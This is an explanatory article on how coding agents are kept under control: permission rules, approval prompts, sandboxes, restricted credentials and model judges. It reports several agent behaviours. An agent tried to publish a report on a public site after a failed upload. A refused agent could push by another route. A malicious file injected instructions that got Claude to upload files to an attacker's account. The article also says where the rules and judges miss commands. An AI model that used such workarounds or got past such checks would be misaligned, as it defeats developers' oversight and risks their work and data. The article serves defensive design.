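Splitting becomes less useful as lines get longer, because every part has to be allowed. If each part had a 95% chance of matching an allow rule, independently of the others, a line with four parts would run without a prompt about 81% of the time, and a script with twenty parts about 36% of the time. When the script did trigger a prompt, the developer would have to read all of it to answer. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes tool permissions as "of limited use" when an agent wants to run a complicated script, and presents limits enforced by the operating system as a way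 to handle such scripts.

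## What happens to a command nobody foresaw?

The repair job's short configuration allows `pytest`, `git add` and `git commit`, and denies `git push`. No rule covers `python -m pytest`, which harmlessly runs the same tests, or `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. If the developer had spent the morning on edits without committing them, `git reset --hard` would destroy that work. The default decision determines what happens to both commands.

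| Default decision | `python -m pytest` (harmless) | `git reset --hard` (harmful) | Error this design makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The tests run | The developer loses the edits | Lets harmful commands through |
| Refuse | The tests don't run | The edits survive | Blocks useful commands |
| Ask | The tests run once the developer accepts | The edits survive only if the developer refuses | Interrupts harmless work, and fails when the developer answers wrongly |

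Asking a person can lead to either of the other two errors, since they may refuse the tests out of caution or approve the reset out of habit.

Claude Code offers all three defaults as modes. Manual mode asks the user, `dontAsk` refuses the command and `bypassPermissions` runs it. Anthropic advises developers to use `bypassPermissions` only in a container or virtual machine, where the agent can't cause damage. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, according to the company's August announcement that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't give the share of those sessions that run in a container.

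Zed lets developers set a default for each tool and a general default for everything else. Setting the general default to `allow` removes most prompts, but deny rules, confirmation rules and the editor's built-in security rules still apply.

Under Codex's usual default, whether a command needs approval depends partly on what it tries to reach. In the preset described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands run in the working folder without a prompt, and Codex asks before a command uses the network or edits files elsewhere. This would let the tests run without interrupting anyone. But the morning's edits are also in the working folder, so a program could overwrite them without causing a prompt.

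Asking a person to approve an unforeseen command works only while somebody is there to answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away under the older default. In an overnight job, an approval prompt leaves the agent waiting until morning unless the harness treats silence as a refusal.

### The same text with different effects

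These errors all occur because a rule checks the text of a command, while the harm comes from the command's effect, which also depends on the state of the computer. For example, `git reset --hard` destroys uncommitted edits if the repository has any and changes nothing if it doesn't. No pattern can distinguish the two cases, because the command's text is the same in both.

A harness can check the current state before it allows or blocks a command. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model judge receives the repository's current status before judging a command that could discard uncommitted work. A developer could get some of the same benefit from a hook that runs `git status` before a reset and asks for confirmation only if uncommitted work would be lost. But somebody has to think of such a check for each kind of command, so it doesn't help with a command that nobody foresaw.

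Conversely, different texts can have the same effect, as with the various ways to push. Chen and Lin distinguish text from effect in their definitions, where a deny rule tests the "surface form" of a command and an operation is a change in the computer's state.

Anthropic says a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A security boundary is a limit that should hold even against someone trying to cross it.

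When a deny rule misses a command, what happens depends on the other rules and the mode. Under the repair job's configuration, an unusual form of `git push` matches no rule, so Manual mode prompts for approval. If the developer had instead allowed every git command and denied only `git push`, the unusual form would match the allow rule and run without a prompt. A gap in a deny rule is therefore most dangerous when a broad allow rule or a default of running everything lets the missed command run.

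Other makers give similar warnings about allow rules. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* cautions that a command matching an automatic approval rule "isn't proof that its effects are safe". Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, describes its allowlist as "not a security guarantee". Because these rules match a command's text, an allow rule can approve a command with unexpected effects, and a deny rule can miss a command that has the effect its author feared.

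Faults in the checking software add to these gaps. A survey by Adversa AI found gaps in the command checks of 10 of 11 popular open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists five October advisories on agent software, not all of them about command lists. Updates fix the flaws in Mistral Vibe (2.25.4), Junie CLI (26.8.3) and the Claude Agent SDK for Python (0.2.121). Roo Code has been discontinued and will get no fix, and the status of ZCode is unclear.

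### What a person sees at the prompt

An approval prompt leaves the developer to work out a command's effect from its text. For the reset, Claude Code would show the command and a short description, perhaps "Return to the last commit". That description is accurate, but it doesn't mention the morning's edits. The developer has to remember them or open another window and check.

The model writes the description that accompanies each command, so a mistaken model can describe a harmful command as routine. Anthropic removes these descriptions before its model judge reviews a command, because they might lead the judge to approve it. A person at the prompt still sees them, so it makes sense to read the command first and treat the description as the model's claim about it.

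Approving a command doesn't limit what it does. Anthropic notes that a shell command the developer has approved can still write anywhere the user account can. Microsoft says that stopping the agent or restoring its files doesn't undo finished commands, network requests or deployments. For a command like the reset, the approval prompt may be the last chance to prevent the damage.

### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

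Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode mentions the 93% acceptance rate without giving the number of users, the period or the kinds of commands. By August, the company's figure was 97%. The August announcement doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a change in users, commands or the way Anthropic counted.

Chen and Lin conclude from the 93% approval rate that users tend to approve anything without thinking. In August, Anthropic says more cautiously that the 97% rate suggests many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users would have good reason to approve those commands, so the rate can't prove fatigue.

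The table compares four imaginary reviewers, each of whom answers 1,000 prompts. Ten of the proposed commands are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the harmful commands | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses all the harmful commands and some harmless ones | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Misses every harmful command but refuses some harmless ones | 0 | 30 | 97% |

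The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one prevents all the harm and the other prevents none. A developer may have good reason to refuse a harmless command, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. The approval rate counts these refusals together with refusals of harmful commands, which they can easily outnumber when harmful commands are rare.

A reviewer that doesn't get tired can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. In OpenAI's internal use, the judge approved about 99% of these requests. In separate tests, it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Codex's requests differ from Claude Code's prompts, but the results show that a reviewer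 can approve most requests and still be fairly good at detecting bad ones.

Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, which Claude presents for approval before it starts a larger piece of work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that the same people do push back when they stop to read, but plans also give them much more to disagree with. A developer may reject a sound plan because it changes too many files, but has little reason to object to a request to list a folder. The gap is consistent with fatigue, but it would probably exist without it.

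### Testing reviewers with a planted command

To distinguish fatigue from deserved approval, a researcher can plant a harmful command, which people should refuse, among ordinary ones and record how often they refuse it. A low refusal rate means that reviewers miss harmful commands. The researcher can also plant the command after different numbers of prompts to see whether the refusal rate falls as the session goes on, which is evidence of fatigue.

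Anthropic ran a test of this kind and published the results in August. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

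Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% or the 97%, because testers should have refused every planted command.

But the results suggest that fatigue within a session isn't the main problem. About 83% of the testers approved the command even when it came near the beginning. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. Trębacz and colleagues cite both fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand. Fewer prompts would help a tired reviewer but not one who can't tell what a command does.

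The announcement doesn't say whether the timing of the planted command was randomized for each tester. If it wasn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the developer in the repair job. Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual prompts with a model judge, so a replication by another group would be useful.

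Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. So harmful commands do get past users in real work. But the percentage applies only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic's figures don't include how many harmful commands users refused.

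A team can estimate whether its prompts are worth the interruption. Suppose a harmful command would lose the team eight hours of work and each prompt takes 15 seconds to answer. If the developer catches every harmful command, asking saves time when more than about one in 1,900 unmatched commands is harmful. If the developer catches only 13.6% of them, asking saves time when more than about one in 260 is harmful. The value of the "ask" default therefore depends heavily on the person answering. The eight hours and 15 seconds are invented, and the calculation leaves out harmless commands that the developer refuses.

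The easiest improvement is to remove approval prompts that always get the same answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises that if too many routine actions need review, developers should first adjust the sandbox limits or add narrow rules. In the repair job, a rule for `python -m pytest` would remove a prompt that appears after almost every edit. With fewer routine prompts, the developer would have more reason to read the one for `git reset --hard`.

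### Conduct after a refusal

The rule against `git push` exists because the developer wants to read the change before the team receives it. That reason applies to every way of pushing, including those the rule doesn't match. An agent that is refused and then pushes another way follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. It should leave the commit unpushed, report the refusal and ask how to proceed.

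This doesn't come naturally to an agent trained to finish tasks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the training creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic's August announcement describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The model judge blocked the attempt. The agent was working around a technical failure rather than a refusal, but the example shows how a second route can do more harm than the first.

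An agent can still do some work after a refusal. When Codex's model judge refuses an action, OpenAI's harness returns the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Under that instruction, the agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask. In the repair job, the agent could still check the commit message again, since that doesn't bring the change any closer to the server.

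After a refusal in auto mode, Anthropic similarly instructs Claude to look for a safer path and not to try to get around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of all refusals. They don't explain in their post how they judged a solution acceptable, and a clever workaround could be mistaken for an acceptable solution.

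The agent can follow the purpose of a rule more easily if the refusal states it. Codex's justification field, which OpenAI says can also appear in approval prompts, is a good place for this:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "The developer reads every change before it leaves this machine. Commit it and report that the push is waiting.",
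    match = ["git push origin main"],
)
```

The pattern still matches only one form of the command, but the justification describes the effect the developer wants to prevent. The justification's second sentence gives the agent something useful to do next.

If the developer answers a plain "No" at a prompt in Claude Code's main conversation, the turn ends and the model can't try anything else until the developer replies. If the developer adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues working. The comment should therefore mention the effect the developer wants to avoid. "Keep my uncommitted edits" is more useful than "Don't run that", which an agent could take to mean only this one command.

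A limit on repeated refusals is a backstop against an agent that ignores the instruction. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The second limit stops an agent that mixes refused requests with acceptable ones. Neither limit stops an agent whose first workaround succeeds, because it receives only one refusal.

When the model judge wrongly refuses an action, Codex lets the user pick that action from a list of refusals and approve one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the judge still reviews the retry and can refuse it again. This is safer than adding an allow rule, which would also cover later commands that the user hasn't seen.

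Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* supports asking the developer after a refusal, although its guidance is much more general. It favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". Taken alone, that could encourage an agent to decide that a badly written deny rule doesn't apply to its case. But the document also says that when people properly act as a check on Claude, for example by telling it to stop an action, Claude should not undermine them, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. An agent that thinks a refusal is mistaken can explain why and leave the decision to the developer.

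Reporting a refused command also helps the developer fix faulty rules. If a pattern meant to stop disk formatting blocks `git log --format=%s` and the agent changes the command without saying so, the bad pattern stays in place for the next session. A short report of the refused command, its purpose and the work left undone gives the developer enough information to correct the rule. In Claude Code, the developer can change the rule while the agent is working, and the new rule applies from the next tool call.

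## What can contain the commands that the lists misjudge?

Suppose the agent in the repair job writes a test whose cleanup step mistakenly deletes a folder of the developer's photographs. The allowlist permits `pytest`, so the harness runs the test. A better rule wouldn't help, because the developer wanted the agent to run `pytest`. A sandbox can protect the photographs, because the operating system checks each file the running process tries to change.

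### How a sandbox limits a running command

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox that Claude Code offers for shell commands. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system, and on Linux it uses bubblewrap, a program that starts other programs with restricted access. The limits apply to the command, however it is worded, and to every program it starts, directly or indirectly. If `pytest` runs a test that runs a script, the script has the same limits as `pytest`.

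By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder and its subfolders, but it can read nearly everything on the computer. Its network traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections to permitted hosts. No host is permitted at first, and Claude Code asks the developer when a command requests a new one.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a misled agent could send out private keys it can read. Without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access.

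A developer who turns on the sandbox can choose auto-allow mode, where sandboxed commands run without a prompt, or regular permissions mode, where the usual rules and prompts still apply. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or the period. The figure measures convenience rather than security, since a sandbox with careless limits could save just as many prompts.

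In auto-allow mode, deny rules still block the commands they match, but Anthropic says that ask rules apply only to commands that fall back to the regular approval process. An ask rule for deleting a branch would therefore not cause a prompt if the deletion could run inside the sandbox. A developer who relies on ask rules should choose regular permissions.

By default, Claude Code can run a command without a sandbox in two cases. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the regular rules, and a broad allow rule might approve it. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents these retries.

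In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents, all running the same model, programming tasks with misleading or malicious material planted in the project and its tools, and compared the results with each security setting on and off. Network isolation reduced the share of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but performance on the legitimate tasks fell by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode reduced the share of successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.8%, but performance fell by 34 points.

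Those losses are large, but they may not apply to the repair job, which uses no network once the project's packages are installed. The starting rates also differ too much to say which setting protects better. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 agents in all and found that about half of the confirmed security mechanisms were off by default.

### What a sandbox still permits

The agent has to be able to change the project, so it can also damage it. `git reset --hard` changes only files in the working folder, and in the sandbox's auto-allow mode it would run without a prompt unless a deny rule matched it. Without that prompt, the developer would have had no chance to save the morning's edits.

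Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes finer limits on file access in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A user can share a folder with Cowork as read-only, as fully writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Under the third option, the agent could presumably still replace a file's contents with something useless.

Code that the agent writes in the project can also do harm later, if the developer runs it by hand outside the sandbox with full rights. Anthropic similarly warns that making additional folders writable could let the agent's changes take effect outside the sandbox, if one of those folders contains programs or settings that other processes load.

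A permitted network host creates a different gap, because the proxy checks where data goes but not why it is sent. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers. In an attack that an outside researcher disclosed, a malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's account at Anthropic, which the proxy did not block because every connection went to a permitted host.

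Anthropic now describes each permitted host as a "capability grant", since permission to reach a host includes everything the host lets people do. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token. For Claude Code, the company warns against permitting broad hosts such as `github.com`, where anyone can have an account. The standard proxy relies on the host name a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A team that needs more certainty can install a proxy that decrypts and checks that traffic.

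Credentials are a third gap. By default, a sandboxed command can read the folders that hold a developer's SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and Amazon passwords. Adding those folders to `denyRead` prevents this. Shell commands also inherit Claude Code's environment settings, including any passwords stored there. The developer can turn on an option that removes credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers from the inherited settings, but it is off by default.

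Anthropic tested this risk on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send out a file of credentials. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Because the request came from the user, checking whether Claude was following its user's wishes would not have caught the problem. According to Anthropic, only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped it.

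The sandbox software can also be faulty. Anthropic found that the widely used components held up, while the parts it had built itself, such as the proxy, failed. Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes seldom document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

### Which commands may leave the sandbox

When commands run in a sandbox by default, a list doesn't have to approve each harmless one. It can instead cover the exceptions that run outside the sandbox, but a mistake in the list then does more harm. In OpenAI's Codex, routine commands run inside the sandbox without matching any rule, and `allow` rules specify which commands may run outside it without a prompt.

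People write broad rules here too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Any Python program the agent writes can then run outside the sandbox, with access to everything the account can reach. Such a rule is worse than no rules, because without it the same program would have run inside the sandbox or needed approval.

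In Claude Code, a command that matches an allow rule normally still runs inside the sandbox, while commands listed in a separate setting, `excludedCommands`, run outside it. Some programs need this setting because they don't work in the sandbox, such as Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Anthropic advises keeping the list short, but administrators can't stop developers from adding to it. If a program only needs to write to one more folder, making that folder writable is safer than excluding the program.

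OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of its own use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval. The other 720 went to a model judge, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of those refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The 9,280 actions inside the sandbox got no review. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that actions permitted there run without further checks. Deny rules are useful for blocking harmful commands that a sandbox permits but the job doesn't need, such as `git reset --hard` in Claude Code.

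An organisation can prevent users from turning the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which restricts users to two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that limits writing to the workspace. The configuration also allows expected network hosts, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Keeping the harness outside

Wherever the limits are, the agent's commands must not be able to change the software that enforces them. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect, an evaluation framework, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. A command that destroys everything in the sandbox therefore leaves Inspect, its rules and its logs intact.

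This design also lets the same harness work with different sandboxes. The toolkit supports Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for larger ones and virtual machines for high-risk ones. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a program has to break through more to reach the real computer.

The harness still has to read results from the sandbox. UK AISI says that an agent might in future use this channel to attack Inspect's own code, and that it is considering countermeasures.

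Claude Code also runs its harness outside the sandbox and only the shell commands inside it, and the sandbox prevents those commands from changing Claude Code's settings files. But the harness decides whether to use the sandbox for each command, so Anthropic notes that an injected prompt or a careless approval could lead it to run a command without the sandbox's limits. The first version of Cowork avoided this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where no part of it could make exceptions. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, but code still runs inside it.

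### Accounts and credentials with few rights

A process has the rights of the account that starts it, so a developer can also limit an agent by giving it its own account. In the repair job, that account could have a separate copy of the repository (a clone) and no access to the developer's home folder. This is cruder than a sandbox, because every command gets the same rights and the network stays open. But the account's limits apply to the whole harness, whereas Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, and the permission rules govern the built-in file tools.

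Root, the administrator's account, is the worst choice for running an agent. Claude Code refuses to run as root with its permission checks off unless it detects a recognised sandbox.

Credentials can limit what an agent does on other computers. The team's server checks a credential on every push. If the agent's credential is read-only, the server rejects the push whatever command the agent used, which a deny rule for `git push` can't guarantee. The same credential keeps the agent from deleting branches on the server, because that also takes a push.

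Anthropic uses a more flexible version in Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions on remote machines. The real git credential stays outside the sandbox, and git inside the sandbox uses a restricted credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks each request, including whether a push goes to the branch set for that session, before attaching the real credential and forwarding the request to GitHub. The agent can therefore push only to that branch.

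Restricted credentials are useful beyond git. For the Kubernetes commands that OpenAI's engineers allow, an account that cannot read stored passwords would close a gap in the allowlist. Anthropic notes that a team can use an agent much more widely if the agent has read-only database access. Each Cowork session has its own restricted token, and revoking it leaves the user's token valid.

### Narrow tools in place of a shell

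Another option is not to give the agent a shell. UK AISI treats tools as one of three dimensions of isolation, alongside the host computer and the network. At the strict end, the model can't run code at all and gets only specific tools. For the repair job, the harness could offer one tool that runs the tests and another that makes a commit:

```python
def commit(message):
    subprocess.run(["git", "commit", "-m", message], check=True)
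```

The model supplies only the message, which no shell interprets. There is no tool for pushing, so the harness needs no rule against it.

The tool for running tests is less safe, because it runs whatever code the agent has written. That code could run git push, so narrow tools don't replace a sandbox in any job that involves running new code. Mak and colleagues found lower scores for agents without a shell, which suggests that narrow tools also limit what an agent can do well. Such tools suit a narrow, repetitive job better than general programming.

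### Claude Code's model judge

A model judge is meant to assess whether the user wanted a permitted action, which a sandbox or a credential can't do. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and made generally available in July, uses such a judge in place of most approval prompts.

According to Anthropic's engineering post, most actions never reach the judge. File reads, searches and commands that match narrow allow rules run without its approval. So do edits inside the project, because the developer can review them in git. The judge checks other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It is instructed to assess an action's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge considers the script's contents. It treats a chain of commands joined by `&&` as one action.

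The judge works in two stages. The first is a quick check that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. This saves time because the slower stage runs only for flagged actions, but an action that passes the quick check is not reviewed again.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, or the results of earlier commands, which might contain injected instructions. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. Anthropic also tried a judge that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

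The table gives the error rates that Anthropic published in March.

| Test | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the task | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

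The second stage removes most of the needless refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". That is nine of the 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, and the judge treated this as consent to overwrite history on the server. Anthropic has tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions, but every change so far has done more harm than good.

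In newer results from Anthropic's August announcement, the judge blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%) in the study where paid testers refused only 143. Those commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than a helpful action that goes slightly too far. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the judge with artificial cases. After Anthropic used some of the findings to improve the judge, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

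An outside test with 72 prompt injection scenarios is weak evidence that the judge stops attacks. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off, so the judge had almost nothing left to prevent.

In the repair job, the developer wants to read the change before the agent pushes anything, but one of the judge's default exceptions lets the agent push to the session's working branch. The developer can write "don't push" in the request, which is part of the judge's input, but a deny rule and a read-only credential are more dependable.

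Codex's judge has a narrower role, since it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when deletion and tampering were included, partly because the judge rated some of those cases too minor to block. They don't treat the judge as a guarantee of security, and Anthropic similarly describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

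### Fixed rules first, then a model

A judge that reads every command takes time, and its answers can vary. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a checker that decides most cases by fixed rules. The checker first normalises the command, rewriting it in a standard form without running it, and then applies the rules to that form, so superficial differences in wording matter less.

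CARE gives the normalised command four scores between 0 and 1. They measure the kind of action, the sensitivity of the files it touches, its match with 139 known risky patterns, and signs of danger in its structure. The total is a weighted sum:

`total = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure`

CARE runs the command if the total is below 0.15 and refuses it if the total is 0.35 or higher. A command that scores 0.6 for its action and 0 for everything else gets a total of 0.18, which is in the uncertain range between these thresholds. CARE refuses an uncertain command outright if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as any access to a file of secrets. It sends the other uncertain commands to a language model, which must refuse any it is unsure about.

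Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands (220 dangerous and 329 safe) that they hadn't used to tune it. The table compares CARE with a short blocklist and with a language model that judges every command.

| Checker | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 22 patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model for every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
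| CARE, fixed rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the language model | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE's F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands it refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct, was 85.64%. It sent only 23 of the 549 commands to the model. Those commands take longer, and the slowest 1% of all commands waited about 50 milliseconds or more, a delay that a developer would hardly notice. But Liu and colleagues used a server with four powerful graphics processors, so the model would be slower on a laptop.

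On this test, the language model's only effect was to allow three safe commands that would otherwise have been refused, all of which copied files between computers. Three cases are too few to establish that it helps. It made the results worse in another test, for which Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands for harmful purposes. They used an isolated container to run the commands that each checker allowed. Without a checker, 74.83% of the 600 succeeded. CARE's fixed rules alone reduced this to 37.33%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.50%, because the model approved commands that the rules had correctly marked as uncertain. The same model had written the commands, which may be why it approved them. An unattended agent is therefore probably safer if the harness refuses uncertain commands.

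Real work contains far fewer dangerous commands than the test did, so a larger share of CARE's refusals would be mistakes. Liu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 of the dangerous commands and miss 24, and it would also refuse about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, even though it would refuse fewer than 1% of the harmless commands. The false refusal rate was higher on three other collections of commands, at 8% to 13%, partly because some of their safe commands looked risky.

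CARE checks one command at a time without the user's request, so it can't distinguish a reset that the user asked for from one that the agent chose. Most of the dangerous commands in the main test came from collections of attack techniques, so the 75.91% is weak evidence of how CARE handles honest mistakes. The figure also isn't comparable with the results for auto mode, which was tested on different actions. Liu and colleagues recommend using CARE alongside a sandbox.

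### A configuration for the repair job

The developer first creates a separate account for the agent on the same machine and closes the home folder to it. The account gets its own clone of the repository with the project's packages installed, but no credential for the team's server, because testing and committing happen locally. If the agent later has to fetch new commits, a read-only credential is enough. These settings for Claude Code go in the clone:

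```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(pytest *)",
      "Bash(git add *)",
      "Bash(git commit *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(git reset --hard *)",
      "WebFetch",
      "WebSearch"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The developer chooses regular permissions for the sandbox and starts the session in auto mode, so the model judge reviews shell commands that no rule covers. `python -m pytest` no longer needs its own rule because the judge can approve it, and inside the sandbox the command can do no more than `pytest` can.

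No network host is on the permitted list. By default, Claude Code would ask about each new host, and a tired developer might approve one. The administrator-controlled setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly` makes Claude Code block unlisted hosts without asking.

| Unwanted outcome | Control that stops it | What the lists add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes the commit or deletes a colleague's branch on the server | The account has no credential that permits a push | A deny rule refuses the usual command at once |
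| A private file reaches an outside server | The sandbox permits no network hosts | Deny rules remove the two web tools |
| A faulty test deletes files outside the project | The sandbox permits writing only in the project folder | Nothing |
| The developer loses the morning's edits | The edits are in another account's clone | Nothing |

In the separate clone, the agent can't see the morning's edits, so the developer may have to reconcile them with the fix afterwards.

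The agent can still damage its own clone. A test could delete the unfinished fix, or the commit could contain a harmful mistake that the tests and the judge both missed. Losing the clone does little harm, because the developer can make another and start again. A harmful commit is more serious, because its code will have the developer's full rights when the developer runs it in the ordinary account. The developer should therefore read the change before running the tests there, not just before pushing.
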